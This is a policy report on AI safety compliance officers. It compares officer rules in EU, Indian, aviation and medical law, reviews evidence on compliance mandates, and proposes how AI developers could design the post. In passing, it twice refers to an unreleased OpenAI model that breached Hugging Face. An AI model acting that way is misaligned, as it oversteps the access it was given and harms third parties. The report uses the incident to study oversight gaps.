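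Several companies that develop general-purpose AI already need a head of compliance under Article 41 of the DSA. Google, Meta and Microsoft have services on the European Commission's list, and so does X, the social network in the same group as xAI. The Commission designated these services as search engines, social networks and so on, not because of the companies' models. But in January 2026 it opened an investigation of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and of X's recommendation systems, which shows that the DSA can apply to an AI model built into a platform.

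ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot the European Commission has designated in its own right under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, it became a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. By then OpenAI must have an independent head of compliance for ChatGPT and give regulators that person's name.

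The designation may not cover everything ChatGPT does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that it rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, while most people experience ChatGPT as a chat with a model that doesn't necessarily search the web. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function, because the DSA requires a provider to examine its service's "related systems". The Commission has not settled the question.

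Even on the broad reading, Article 41 is a poor substitute for a requirement to appoint an AI safety officer. It applies to services offered to the public, so it would probably not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face. Help with biological weapons could perhaps count as a risk to public security, but the DSA was written mainly to deal with what people see and share online. A company with no designated service does not need the officer, and Anthropic had none when the Commission designated ChatGPT.

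### What auditors found at X

X's first audit under the DSA shows how hard it is to judge whether a compliance officer has enough authority. In X's *Independent Audit* (2024), which covered the year to August 2024, the consultancy FTI Consulting found that X had appointed an independent compliance officer who reported directly to the chief executive. But the compliance function had "experienced challenges in asserting its authority" and needed more influence over the company's decisions. FTI also found too little evidence that the management body was actively involved in decisions about risk, and could not tell what resources had gone to managing risk.

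FTI nonetheless gave X a "positive" conclusion on the paragraph that requires the function to have "sufficient authority, stature and resources". FTI may have been lenient because the function was new and FTI had seen little of its work. Still, anyone who read only the table of conclusions would think X had no problem with its officer's authority.

Across the industry, companies did best on duties they could prove with a document. Deloitte, which carried out some of the audits, compared all the first-year reports and found that two of the duties with the best results were having a contact point for the authorities and the management body's yearly approval of risk policies. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed the same nineteen audits and found that on systemic risk the auditors mostly checked only procedures. For example, when a company had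 to decide whether a new feature was risky enough to need its own assessment, auditors recommended a clearer policy for deciding but did not say which features should have been assessed.

FTI was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a company managed its systemic risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the Commission's open investigation, and replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO for the second year. BDO gave no conclusion wherever the Commission was investigating. Albert sees this as a sign that platforms may be able to capture the audits. Changing auditors is legal, and some EU rules require it to protect the auditor's independence. But a critical auditor may be the best support for a compliance officer whom executives ignore, and X could replace its critical auditor after one report.

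### India's personally liable officer

India's February 2021 rules for social media companies take almost the opposite approach to the GDPR. A company with more than five million registered users in India must appoint a chief compliance officer who is a senior employee and lives in the country. If the officer fails to ensure that the company takes the care the law requires, the officer can be liable in legal proceedings over users' posts, but has a right to a hearing first. A company that breaks the rules can also lose its legal protection against liability for those posts.

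Companies had three months to comply. Twitter (now X) objected publicly to making one employee criminally liable for what appeared on its platform, and missed the deadline. In July the government told the Delhi High Court that the company had lost its legal protection. Twitter then disclosed that its compliance officer was a "contingent worker" hired through an outside contractor, and the judge criticised this because the rules required a senior employee. In August Twitter appointed a permanent officer, and the government told the court that the company now appeared to comply.

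The government got the appointment it wanted from Twitter within about six months of issuing the rules. The threat to the company's own legal protection is the more likely reason. Personal liability probably wasn't, since Twitter had objected to it.

The Indian rule also comes close to creating the scapegoat problem. Twitter made its main decisions about content in San Francisco, so an officer in India could be liable for other people's decisions. Britain's regime for senior bankers avoids this by matching each manager's liability to the part of the business they run.

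A liable employee in the country also gives the government a way to pressure the company over any demand. In 2022 India's IT ministry warned Twitter of criminal proceedings if it did not obey orders to block certain posts and accounts. Twitter complied but challenged some of the orders in court as excessive, and lost in 2023. A lawmaker who wants to make an AI company's officer personally liable should consider which orders a future government might enforce this way.

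### Aviation's accountable executive

American aviation law places responsibility for safety first on the person who runs the business. Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations has for years required large passenger airlines to have a safety management system, an organised way of finding hazards, reducing risks, checking that precautions work and training staff. In April 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the rule to charter and air-tour operators and to companies that both design and build aircraft, and gave them time to comply.

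Under the aviation rule, each company must name an accountable executive who has final authority over its operations and controls the money and staff those operations require. This executive keeps ultimate responsibility for safety, whatever other jobs they have. The definition makes it difficult to appoint someone respectable but powerless. In the weapons filter example, if the chief executive can overrule the head of product's decision to launch, the chief executive would be the accountable executive.

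The accountable executive signs the company's safety policy, makes sure staff know about it and reviews it regularly. The policy must set safety objectives, commit the company to providing the necessary resources, and explain how employees should report hazards. It must also define which behaviour is unacceptable and when the company will discipline people for it, so employees can tell an honest mistake they should report from misconduct. The company must separately specify which managers have the authority to accept a safety risk. Under such a rule, an AI company would have decided before Tuesday who, if anyone, could accept a 96.

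The company must analyse the risks again whenever it introduces a new system or changes an existing one. A rule like this would have helped settle whether Google's Deep Think update needed new tests.

Part 5 is weaker on independence. The company must also appoint managers to monitor its precautions and report on them to the accountable executive, not to the board. This puts them in a good position to get problems fixed if the executive is willing to listen. If the executive is the problem, Part 5 relies on the FAA, which can inspect the company and suspend or revoke its certificate.

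### The expert panel on Boeing

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture. Boeing already had a safety management system, which it had agreed to develop under a 2015 settlement with the FAA. A panel of outside experts, FAA staff and union representatives began work in 2023. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, surveyed employees and interviewed more than 250 people. In February 2024, it published a report with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

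The panel found that Boeing's documents reflected the international and FAA frameworks for safety management, but that its procedures did not make sure all employees understood their part in the system. The procedures were complicated and kept changing, which confused staff, especially across different sites. The panel also found that people at every level were unfamiliar with the measurements Boeing used to track safety, and that senior managers saw the safety culture differently from other employees.

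Employees also doubted that they could report problems safely. They included Boeing engineers who approve parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf, and so have to be able to disagree with their employer. Boeing had changed the engineers' reporting lines to reduce interference by managers. The panel thought this was an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay or whom to lay off first. That power makes a right to report to someone senior less valuable.

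Shortly before the expert panel finished its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The accident fits the experts' findings, though they did not investigate it. Boeing had a written procedure that required workers to record when they removed parts, so that the parts would be put back. Workers at the factory had opened the plug without making that record, and the aircraft left without the four bolts that hold the plug in place. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight to follow the procedure.

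An inspector who had read only Boeing's documents might well have approved the system. The most damaging findings came from asking employees what they understood and whom they trusted. At an AI company, an inspector could ask several engineers what they would do with a 96 and whether they would expect to suffer for reporting it. If they all gave different answers, the written policy would be of little use.

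### The person responsible for medical devices

EU medical device law is unusually precise about the qualifications a compliance officer needs. Under Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, every manufacturer must have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance". That person needs a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus a year's professional experience in device regulation or quality management. Someone without a relevant degree can qualify with four years of such experience.

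The person responsible for compliance must ensure that the manufacturer checks each device properly before releasing it, keeps the technical documents up to date, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents. If several people share the job, the manufacturer must record in writing who is responsible for what. The manufacturer may not put the person at a disadvantage for carrying out these duties properly, whether they are an employee or an outside contractor.

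A company with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or total assets does not have to employ such a person, but it must have one "permanently and continuously" at its disposal, usually a consultant under contract. This exception reduces the cost of the duty, but it does not allow a company to appoint an unqualified founder. The hypothetical AI company with $80 million in revenue would almost certainly be too large to use it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing Article 15, including its requirements on qualifications.

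An AI law could not copy the list of qualifications unchanged. Device manufacturers can recruit from a large profession with decades of regulatory experience, but very few people have spent even four years managing the risks of frontier models, and most of them work for the companies that would be hiring. A strict requirement might leave a company with only its competitors' staff to choose from. The Digital Services Act has a looser rule, requiring compliance officers to have the knowledge and experience their tasks demand. This is easier to meet but harder for an inspector to enforce.

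### The qualified person for drug safety

A company that sells medicines in the EU must have a "qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance", who runs its system for detecting side effects after a drug goes on sale. The person must live and work in the EU and have adequate theoretical and practical knowledge of drug safety, but EU law does not require a particular degree. If the person has no medical training, a medically trained colleague must assist them, and the company must document the arrangement.

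The drug rule may suit AI better than the device rule because it lets the company make up for expertise the officer lacks, and one person is unlikely to understand law, virology and computer security equally well. The company must give the officer enough authority to influence the safety system, and must describe the whole system in a master file that inspectors can request. The file includes the officer's qualifications and the arrangements for a deputy, so the post should stay filled during a holiday or after a resignation.

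Small drug companies get no general exemption. But like device makers, they can contract the work out, because the law only requires the qualified person to be at the company's disposal. The company remains responsible and must tell the authorities who the person is.

Neither of these officers has an explicit veto over a product's release. EU drug law gives that power to a different specialist, also called a qualified person, who must certify every batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can sell it. This veto is workable because the specialist checks each batch against a specification that regulators have already approved. An AI company usually decides for itself what standard its model must meet.

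### The design choices compared

| Role | Runs the business or monitors it | Required qualifications | Protection for the person | Personal liability in the rule | Relief for small companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection officer | Monitors and advises; may not hold a conflicting role | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | No instructions; no dismissal or penalty for doing the job | None | Can use a contractor; many companies need no officer |
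| Head of compliance, EU Digital Services Act | Monitors, independently of operations | Senior manager with the knowledge and experience the tasks require | Management body must approve removal | None | Applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly EU users |
| Chief compliance officer, India | Ensures that the company complies | Senior employee living in India | A hearing before liability | Yes, for failing to ensure that the company takes due care | Applies only above 5 million registered users |
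| Accountable executive, US aviation | Runs the business | Final authority over operations, with control of money and staff | None specified | None specified, but keeps ultimate responsibility for safety | One-pilot operators are exempt from some requirements |
| Person responsible for regulatory compliance, EU devices | Ensures that the company carries out checks and reports | Relevant degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | No disadvantage for doing the job properly | None | Small companies can use an outside person |
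| Qualified person for drug safety, EU | Runs the safety monitoring system | Adequate knowledge of drug safety, with medical help if needed | Enough authority to influence the system | None specified | No exemption, but can use a contractor |

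## Whether such requirements change what companies do

Studies of banks, factories and other workplaces suggest that requiring companies to name a responsible person and write a plan can change what they do, usually modestly. The effect seems to depend on how much power the person has and how closely the regulator watches. No study appears to have measured the effect of either duty at an AI developer, and the worst harms people fear from AI are too rare to measure.

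### Careful companies and strong officers

Companies choose their own compliance officers, so those with powerful officers already differ from the rest. This selection problem makes it hard to tell whether the officers prevent accidents. Founders who worry about accidents would probably hire a powerful officer and also take more care in many other ways. If their AI companies had fewer accidents, the officers might have prevented some, but the companies might have done just as well without one.

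The bias can also make officers look useless or even harmful, because a company that plans to do something dangerous has more reason to hire a strong officer.

A lawmaker needs to know what would happen at a company that would appoint an officer only because the law required it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing the same company before and after an appointment, which removes the effect of traits that don't change. But if a new chief executive arrived the same year and made other changes, researchers can't tell which effects came from the officer. They can also study appointments prompted by outside pressure. The best approach is to compare companies that a law covers with similar companies that it doesn't, because the legislature decided which companies had to appoint an officer.

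Comparing companies' pollution with a year before a programme began can overstate the programme's effect. About 300 companies joined a voluntary American programme for metal finishers that began in 1998, and they could show that they polluted less than in 1992. But many of the improvements came before the programme started, according to research by Jason Scott Johnston that Coglianese and Nash describe in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. Johnston concluded that the programme had a limited effect at best.

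### Risk officers at American banks

The most detailed evidence on officers comes from banking. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It scored the strength of each company's risk management every year, using six components. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer had executive rank, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than average.

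The study measured each bank's "tail risk" as the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the whole sample, it was 4.7%.

Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on risk management in 2005 and 2006, roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average, had 10.64% lower tail risk during the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008. Between 1995 and 2010, the same difference in scores was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk, depending on the method. This is a small but real improvement. On a very bad day, a bank's shares might have fallen by 4.1% or 4.4% instead of 4.7%. The 13.2% estimate comes from following each bank over time, which deals better with the selection problem.

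Ellul and Yerramilli addressed that problem in two ways. They found that banks with heavy losses in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed. They also looked for an outside influence on each bank's score, and used the amount by which other banks of similar size had raised theirs between 1998 and 2000. The link with lower tail risk remained. This second test is only partly convincing, because banks of similar size often do similar business, and whatever made the others more careful may have affected the bank directly. Ellul and Yerramilli think it is very difficult to separate the effect of risk management from a change in a bank's appetite for risk, and claim only that such changes cannot explain the whole result.

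Only 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008. Having one therefore can't explain why some banks did better than others that year, and a law that required only an appointment would have changed nothing.

The study doesn't establish which component mattered most. When the researchers separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with better oversight. When they followed each bank over the longer period, neither had a significant effect on its own. The study is therefore better evidence for a strong system of risk management, including an active board, than for a strong officer alone.

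### Responsibility for diversity

A 1971 order to US government contractors resembles the proposed AI duties more closely. It required contractors to write plans for the fair representation of women and minorities, with goals and timetables. The rules also required them to put a staff member in charge and give that person the "authority, resources, support of and access to top management" needed for the job.

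Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, asked 708 private workplaces, some of them contractors, when they had adopted various diversity programmes. They combined the answers with the workplaces' staffing reports to the federal government from 1971 to 2002, and compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme, adjusting for national trends.

| Programme | Change in the odds that a manager is a white woman | A black woman | A black man |
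|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Written affirmative action plan | +9% | No significant change | +4% |
| Diversity training | No significant change | −7% | No significant change |
| Evaluating managers on diversity | +6% | No significant change | −8% |

The gains were smaller than the changes in odds may suggest. In the average workplace that appointed full-time diversity staff, white women's share of management jobs rose from 15.7% to an estimated 17.1%, and black women's from 1.4% to 1.6%. Still, putting someone in charge of diversity clearly did more than training or evaluating managers. Training also had better results for white women in workplaces that had already assigned responsibility for diversity through a staff position, a committee or a plan.

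The comparison accounts for differences between workplaces that stay constant over time, but a new manager who cared about diversity might have hired the diversity staff and also promoted more women without their help. Information about the programmes came from the workplaces themselves, sometimes decades after the programmes began. Full-time diversity staff were present in only 4.5% of the yearly observations.

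About 7% of the contractors in the sample never had the required written plan. Kalev and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 3,091 contractors by Jonathan Leonard, who found that employers' goals had a positive effect even though they were wildly optimistic and almost no employer met them. An inspector may therefore find that a company that missed an ambitious target improved more than one that met an easy target.

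### Mandatory pollution plans

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to plan how they would reduce their use of toxic chemicals. The factories had to review how they worked and set their own goals and procedures, but the laws did not require them to cut by a set amount. These laws closely resemble a requirement that an AI company write its own safety policy.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those covered by these laws with those that were not. The covered plants cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. According to Coglianese and Nash, they cut releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than similar plants elsewhere.

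This study has the best design of these for judging a mandate, because a plant can't choose its state's laws except by moving. But a state that passes such a law may also have stricter inspectors or angrier residents, which could explain part of the reduction. The plants also reported the figures themselves, and a total in pounds counts a mild chemical the same as a deadly one.

In *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, Bui and Kapon (2011) studied a wider group of state pollution programmes. They followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and found that the programmes cut an average plant's yearly toxic releases by 11% to 15%. They used differences in when states started their programmes to separate the effect from general trends. The programmes offered technical advice, grants and awards, and some charged fees or penalised plants for not reporting, so the result does not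 isolate the effect of compulsory planning.

Fees and penalties changed plants' releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. AI companies may likewise take more care over published test scores than over what inspectors cannot see, such as how staff use an unreleased model.

Some other research that Coglianese and Nash collected is less encouraging. A survey of 3,200 manufacturing plants compared those whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system with those that had none. The plants with a system reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills and leaks, but did not differ significantly in other respects. In a successful project to clean up the Charles River in Boston, the government set goals and focused managers' attention on water quality, but the researchers thought enforcement actions had played a major part in the success.

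If all factories were alike, a regulator could tell them which equipment to install. If it could easily measure the harm, it could set a limit and let each factory decide how to meet it. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, recommend requiring companies to plan mainly where neither approach works well. AI fits this description, since the companies know far more about their models than any official does, and nobody can directly measure how much a model adds to the risk of a biological attack.

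They also warn that this kind of regulation involves officials much more deeply in a company's affairs, partly because Coglianese and Lazer found it unclear what counts as "good management". A lawmaker who chooses it to save the government money will probably be disappointed. It is attractive when harm is hard to measure, since the government could otherwise limit the harm directly, but that also makes its effects hard to evaluate. Bennear could test the planning laws only because someone was recording how many pounds of toxic chemicals were released.

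### Promises of self-policing

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies keep a promise to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep it.

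This evidence is weaker because regulators don't choose at random whom to watch or threaten. A plant that received a threat may already have been worse in ways the data did not capture.

The finding about threats is a problem for supporters of a mandate, since a company that writes a policy because the law requires it is acting under a kind of threat. Gallagher's contrast between Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy and the thinner document it wrote for California is consistent with that finding. The finding about poor compliers is a bigger problem, because the companies that most need to change seem the least likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

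Activists, as well as regulators, can do some of the monitoring. Short told Ruvinsky, for *Virtue or Else*, that activists offer "another source of surveillance". Groups such as the Midas Project already monitor AI companies, but they can check a company's conduct against its policy only if they can read the policy.

Even a company that reports its own violations may not report the serious ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces fines for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the typical violation disclosed under this policy was relatively minor. Disclosed violations more often concerned paperwork, and less often emissions, than those the agency found itself. An AI inspector can still use a company's report that it finished its tests three days late, but shouldn't assume that the same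 company would volunteer something that could stop a launch.

### Window dressing

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in 2003 that there was little evidence that internal compliance programmes deter misconduct. In Krawiec's view, many are "cosmetic" and serve mainly to improve a company's reputation and reduce its legal liability. If so, a law that rewards companies for having a programme could leave the public worse off, because companies would gain protection from liability without having to change their conduct.

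The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this can happen without anyone setting out to deceive. When a law doesn't specify what counts as compliance, employers create something visible, such as an antidiscrimination office. Other employers copy it, and judges come to treat the office itself as a sign of fair treatment. Edelman and colleagues examined federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures without asking whether they worked. AI regulators could make the same mistake. Nobody yet knows what a good compliance office at an AI company looks like, so regulators may settle for what the largest companies have.

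Symbolic offices can still do some good. According to Kalev and colleagues, Edelman and Petterson found in 1999 that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity on their own, but did expand recruitment programmes, which increased it. An inspector should therefore ask which practices changed after the compliance officer arrived.

A compliance office may also outlast the pressure that created it. Kelly and Dobbin, in *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, trace how vague law and active enforcement led employers to hire antidiscrimination specialists in the 1970s. The Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, but the specialists stayed and recast their programmes as diversity management. A compliance officer at an AI company could similarly keep arguing for safety after the government lost interest. The officer would also have a personal stake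 in keeping the programme going, whether or not it worked.

Cosmetic compliance programmes are hard to tell from real ones. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs* (Soltes, 2018), prosecutors, courts and companies' own managers all struggle to measure the benefits of compliance spending. One difficulty is that a good officer finds more violations, so the number on record can rise while conduct improves.

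In a later review, *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), Coglianese and Nash found that companies with some types of formal compliance system had fewer violations, though the effects were modest. Large organisations also needed managers and a culture that took compliance seriously. Krawiec was right to doubt that formal systems are enough, but calling them "cosmetic" is too strong given the evidence as a whole.

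### Surveys of firms and officers

In 2020, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime for senior bankers, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because few firms would want to tell their regulator that one of its main reforms was ineffective, and the survey had no comparison group.

The regime covered banks more than three years before most other financial firms, which would allow a better test. A researcher could compare misconduct at banks during that period with misconduct at similar businesses not yet covered, such as fund managers. The comparison would be imperfect because banks also faced other new rules after the financial crisis.

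Research on data protection officers has a similar gap. In 2023, regulators across Europe questioned organisations and their officers, and received more than 17,000 responses. Most officers said they had the skills they needed and received no instructions about how to do the job, though some lacked resources or did not report to top management. These responses help inspectors decide what to ask, but they do not establish whether people's data are safer at companies that have an officer.

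### Disasters too rare to count

Researchers could count toxic releases because thousands of factories produce them every year. Suppose instead that ten AI companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a mandate would halve that chance. The probability of a decade with no catastrophe would be 37% without the mandate and 61% with it, so such a decade would be weak evidence that the mandate worked. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 4,700 company-years with the mandate and another 4,700 without it to detect the difference reliably. Ten companies would take 470 years to provide each set of data.

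The banking study comes closest to measuring extreme losses, but it covers the worst 5% of trading days, about a dozen a year, and very few of those involve a bank collapsing.

A regulator could instead count smaller failures, such as missed tests or filters that let dangerous requests through, but companies can reduce these without reducing the risk of a major accident. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and an independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. An AI company might likewise start running its tests on time but still use tests that fail to detect its model's most dangerous capability.

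The evidence about conduct probably transfers to AI better than the evidence about harm. A powerful officer who makes sure that a bank follows its risk limits could plausibly make sure that an AI company runs its tests and postpones a launch if its safety filter blocks only 96 of every 100 harmful requests. But while a factory that cuts its toxic releases has clearly reduced a hazard, nobody knows how much safer the world is when the filter blocks 99 instead.

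The research designs that worked elsewhere are also hard to apply to AI. Bennear could compare plants in different states, but an AI developer usually sells the same model in every state. Only a few companies are near the $500 million revenue threshold, so comparing those just above it with those just below would reveal little. Comparing a company before and after the law is not much better, because its models and competitors change so quickly. Existing studies of AI companies' safety policies mostly grade what the policies contain, so they can't separate the effect of a legal duty from other influences.

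A regulator could learn something by treating each promise in a company's policy as a separate observation. Ten companies with 40 checkable promises each would provide 400 observations. The regulator could choose at random which promises to examine closely in the first year, then check in the second year whether the companies kept those promises better than the others. It would have to avoid telling the companies beforehand which promises it had chosen. If the scrutiny made a company more careful about all its promises, the comparison would understate the effect. But a careful regulator could run this test within a few years.

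In older industries too, it can be inherently difficult to assess rules whose main purpose is to prevent rare catastrophes, according to *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a report by the National Academies, an American scientific advisory body. Regulators of pipelines and offshore drilling in the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway use a mix of rules. They require companies to manage their own risks, but the report found that these requirements usually operate alongside rules about specific hazards, and that regulators must be able to enforce the requirements on companies through audits and inspections. This strengthens the case for an AI law that requires some particular tests and security measures as well as a safety policy.

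## Choosing the officer and protecting the post

A company could quickly meet a duty to appoint a compliance officer by giving the title to an existing employee. Whether that person can do the job depends on their rank, what information they can access, how they are paid and who can dismiss them. These terms are much easier to settle before the first dispute over a launch than during it. The largest AI developers have already settled some of them, though mostly without a compliance officer in mind.

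### The posts that exist now

Anthropic describes its post in the most detail. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees how the company carries out the policy, receives reports of possible breaches, and decides what unclear wording in the policy means.

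The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

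The other developers divide the work among committees and executives. Most of their documents date from 2025, so some of these people may have changed jobs since.

| Developer | Post or body | Who holds it | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, from October 2024 | Approves development and deployment, with the chief executive |
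| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Senior staff chosen by the company's leadership | Recommends safeguards; the leadership decides |
| OpenAI | Head of preparedness | Dylan Scandinaro, hired in February 2026 | Leads the work on dangerous abilities; the leadership decides on releases |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Chaired in 2025 by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University | Can delay a release |
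| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council, and Responsibility and Safety Council | In 2025, Shane Legg led the safety council; Lila Ibrahim and Helen King chaired the other | Review the company's response when a model nears a dangerous threshold |
| Meta | Senior leadership, with no separate officer | The 2025 framework names nobody | Approves a release, or asks for more tests or protections |
| Microsoft | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The 2025 framework names nobody | Make the final decision on deployment |
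| xAI | A "risk owner" for each area, such as weapons or cyberattacks | The 2025 framework names nobody | Manage the risk in their area |

Of these, only OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's officer could clearly stop a chief executive who was determined to launch, and the officer could do so only if Anthropic's policy means that the officer and the chief executive must both agree. The policy has no rule for what happens when they disagree. Google DeepMind's councils may have the same power, but the experts who graded the company for the Future of Life Institute could not tell.

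### An officer who also runs research

The EU code's separation condition keeps the executive who monitors systemic risk out of research and product development. Kaplan's appointment fails that condition if the chief science officer directs research, as the title suggests. But the code calls for the executive who owns the risk to run research or products, so directing research could make Kaplan a natural risk owner.

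Anthropic could keep its arrangement and defend it, but to gain the code's presumption of compliance it would have to give the monitoring to another executive. The six duties divide fairly easily. The person who runs the work can approve models and propose changes to the policy, while the other executive receives reports of breaches, checks contracts and oversees compliance. That executive should also interpret the policy, because the person who wants to launch a model should not decide what an ambiguous phrase requires. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the meaning of one such phrase.

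Anthropic chose a co-founder who runs the science, and such a person understands the tests, hears about problems early and is hard to ignore. A newcomer with fewer conflicting duties might have none of these advantages. But a company can get most of them by making the co-founder the risk owner and having someone else check the co-founder's work.

### Accountable executive, compliance officer or both

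A company should have both, and it should name the accountable executive first. Someone already decides whether to release its models, so the company only has to write down who that is.

A company should also write down what the person it names is responsible for. A head of product is responsible for launches, but the OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face had not been launched. If a company names only its head of product, nobody is responsible for training runs or for what staff do with unreleased models. Most developers will therefore need to name the head of research too, or make the chief executive responsible for everything.

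The compliance officer is the only new post. A company that doesn't want to pay for it may propose that the accountable executive also monitor compliance, which would recreate the problem the officer is meant to solve.

### Rank and background

The officer should have about the same rank as the people whose work they check. A manager three levels below the head of product can still point out that a result of 96 falls short of a required 99, but probably won't press the point after raising it once.

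One drawback of appointing a senior officer is that senior people delegate. An executive reads someone else's summary of the test logs, which a mid-level specialist might read personally. An executive with two or three technical staff who read the logs is probably better than either one alone.

The officer needs both legal and engineering help. A lawyer would notice that the policy says "and" where the head of product has been reading "or", while an engineer would notice that 40 of the 100 test requests are near copies of one another, which makes the test much easier than it looks. If the company has to choose, it should appoint the engineer, because it can hire a good lawyer by the hour but hardly anyone outside the company understands its testing software. The EU's drug safety rule similarly requires an officer without medical training to have a medically trained colleague.

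Most engineers qualified for the post will come from the company's own safety teams, where they may have written the tests they would have to check as compliance officer. They can still be appointed if somebody else reviews those tests until new tests replace them, which may take less than a year at the current pace.

### Reporting line and the power to delay

An officer who reports to the chief executive attends the meetings where executives plan launches, while one who reports to the board can tell it when the chief executive is the problem. The officer can report to both, with the chief executive dealing with everyday matters and a board committee setting the officer's objectives, reading the officer's reports and meeting the officer alone several times a year. Neither reporting line guarantees much. X's officer reported to the chief executive and struggled to assert any authority, while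 TD Bank's reported to the board and did not control the monitoring system.

It is harder to decide how much power the officer should have over a launch. At a minimum, the officer should be able to object on the record, and an executive who goes ahead anyway should have to sign and date a written reason. This imposes little burden and may be enough where executives worry about how such a document would read in court, but it would not stop other executives from releasing the model.

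A full veto, which Anthropic's officer may have, solves that problem but makes the officer share responsibility for every model they approve. The officer will then find it awkward to report later that one of those models should not have been released.

A temporary hold seems better than either. Suppose the officer places a hold on Tuesday, when the 96 comes in. The model can't go out on Thursday, and a board committee has until the following Tuesday to confirm or lift the hold, with written reasons. The company loses three working days if the officer is wrong, and nothing if the officer is right, because the policy already prohibited the launch.

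The officer should be able to use the hold only when the company has missed a written requirement, so that the officer is reporting a fact rather than second-guessing a business decision. A company could then avoid holds by keeping its policy vague, so lawmakers who give the officer this power also need to specify how detailed the policy must be.

### Staff, computing and test results

Signatories to the EU code agree that their management bodies will oversee the resources available to everyone responsible for systemic risk. The code's text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, lists staff, money, information and computing power.

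An AI company's compliance officer may need computing power to rerun a test on the model, whereas a bank's compliance officer needs only a laptop and access to records. The research team wants the same chips for training, and the product team wants them for customers. If the officer has to ask the head of research for time on those chips, the head of research controls whether the test is run. The company should reserve computing time for the officer at the start of the year, before anyone knows which launch this will delay.

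The officer also needs to see every test, not only the last one. Suppose the filters block 96% of dangerous requests on average. On a fresh set of 100 requests, they would block 99 or more about 9% of the time, by luck. If the product team tried ten fresh sets, it would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one pass. An officer who saw only the passing result would sign off in good faith. The simplest solution is to give the officer direct access to the system that stores the results, including those from abandoned tests.

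It would be hard to mislead the officer about a result that many colleagues can look up. Anthropic, for example, promises to share its final Risk Reports, without redactions, with at least 200 employees.

### Pay

The officer's pay should not depend on launches, revenue or, as at TD Bank, on keeping the compliance budget flat. The code lists "setting incentives" that discourage excessive risk-taking as one sign of a healthy risk culture. A company can easily remove a launch bonus from the contract, but shares are harder to deal with because AI companies pay senior staff largely in them. If an officer holds shares worth $4 million and a successful launch would raise the price by 5%, the launch is worth $200,000 to the officer even without a bonus.

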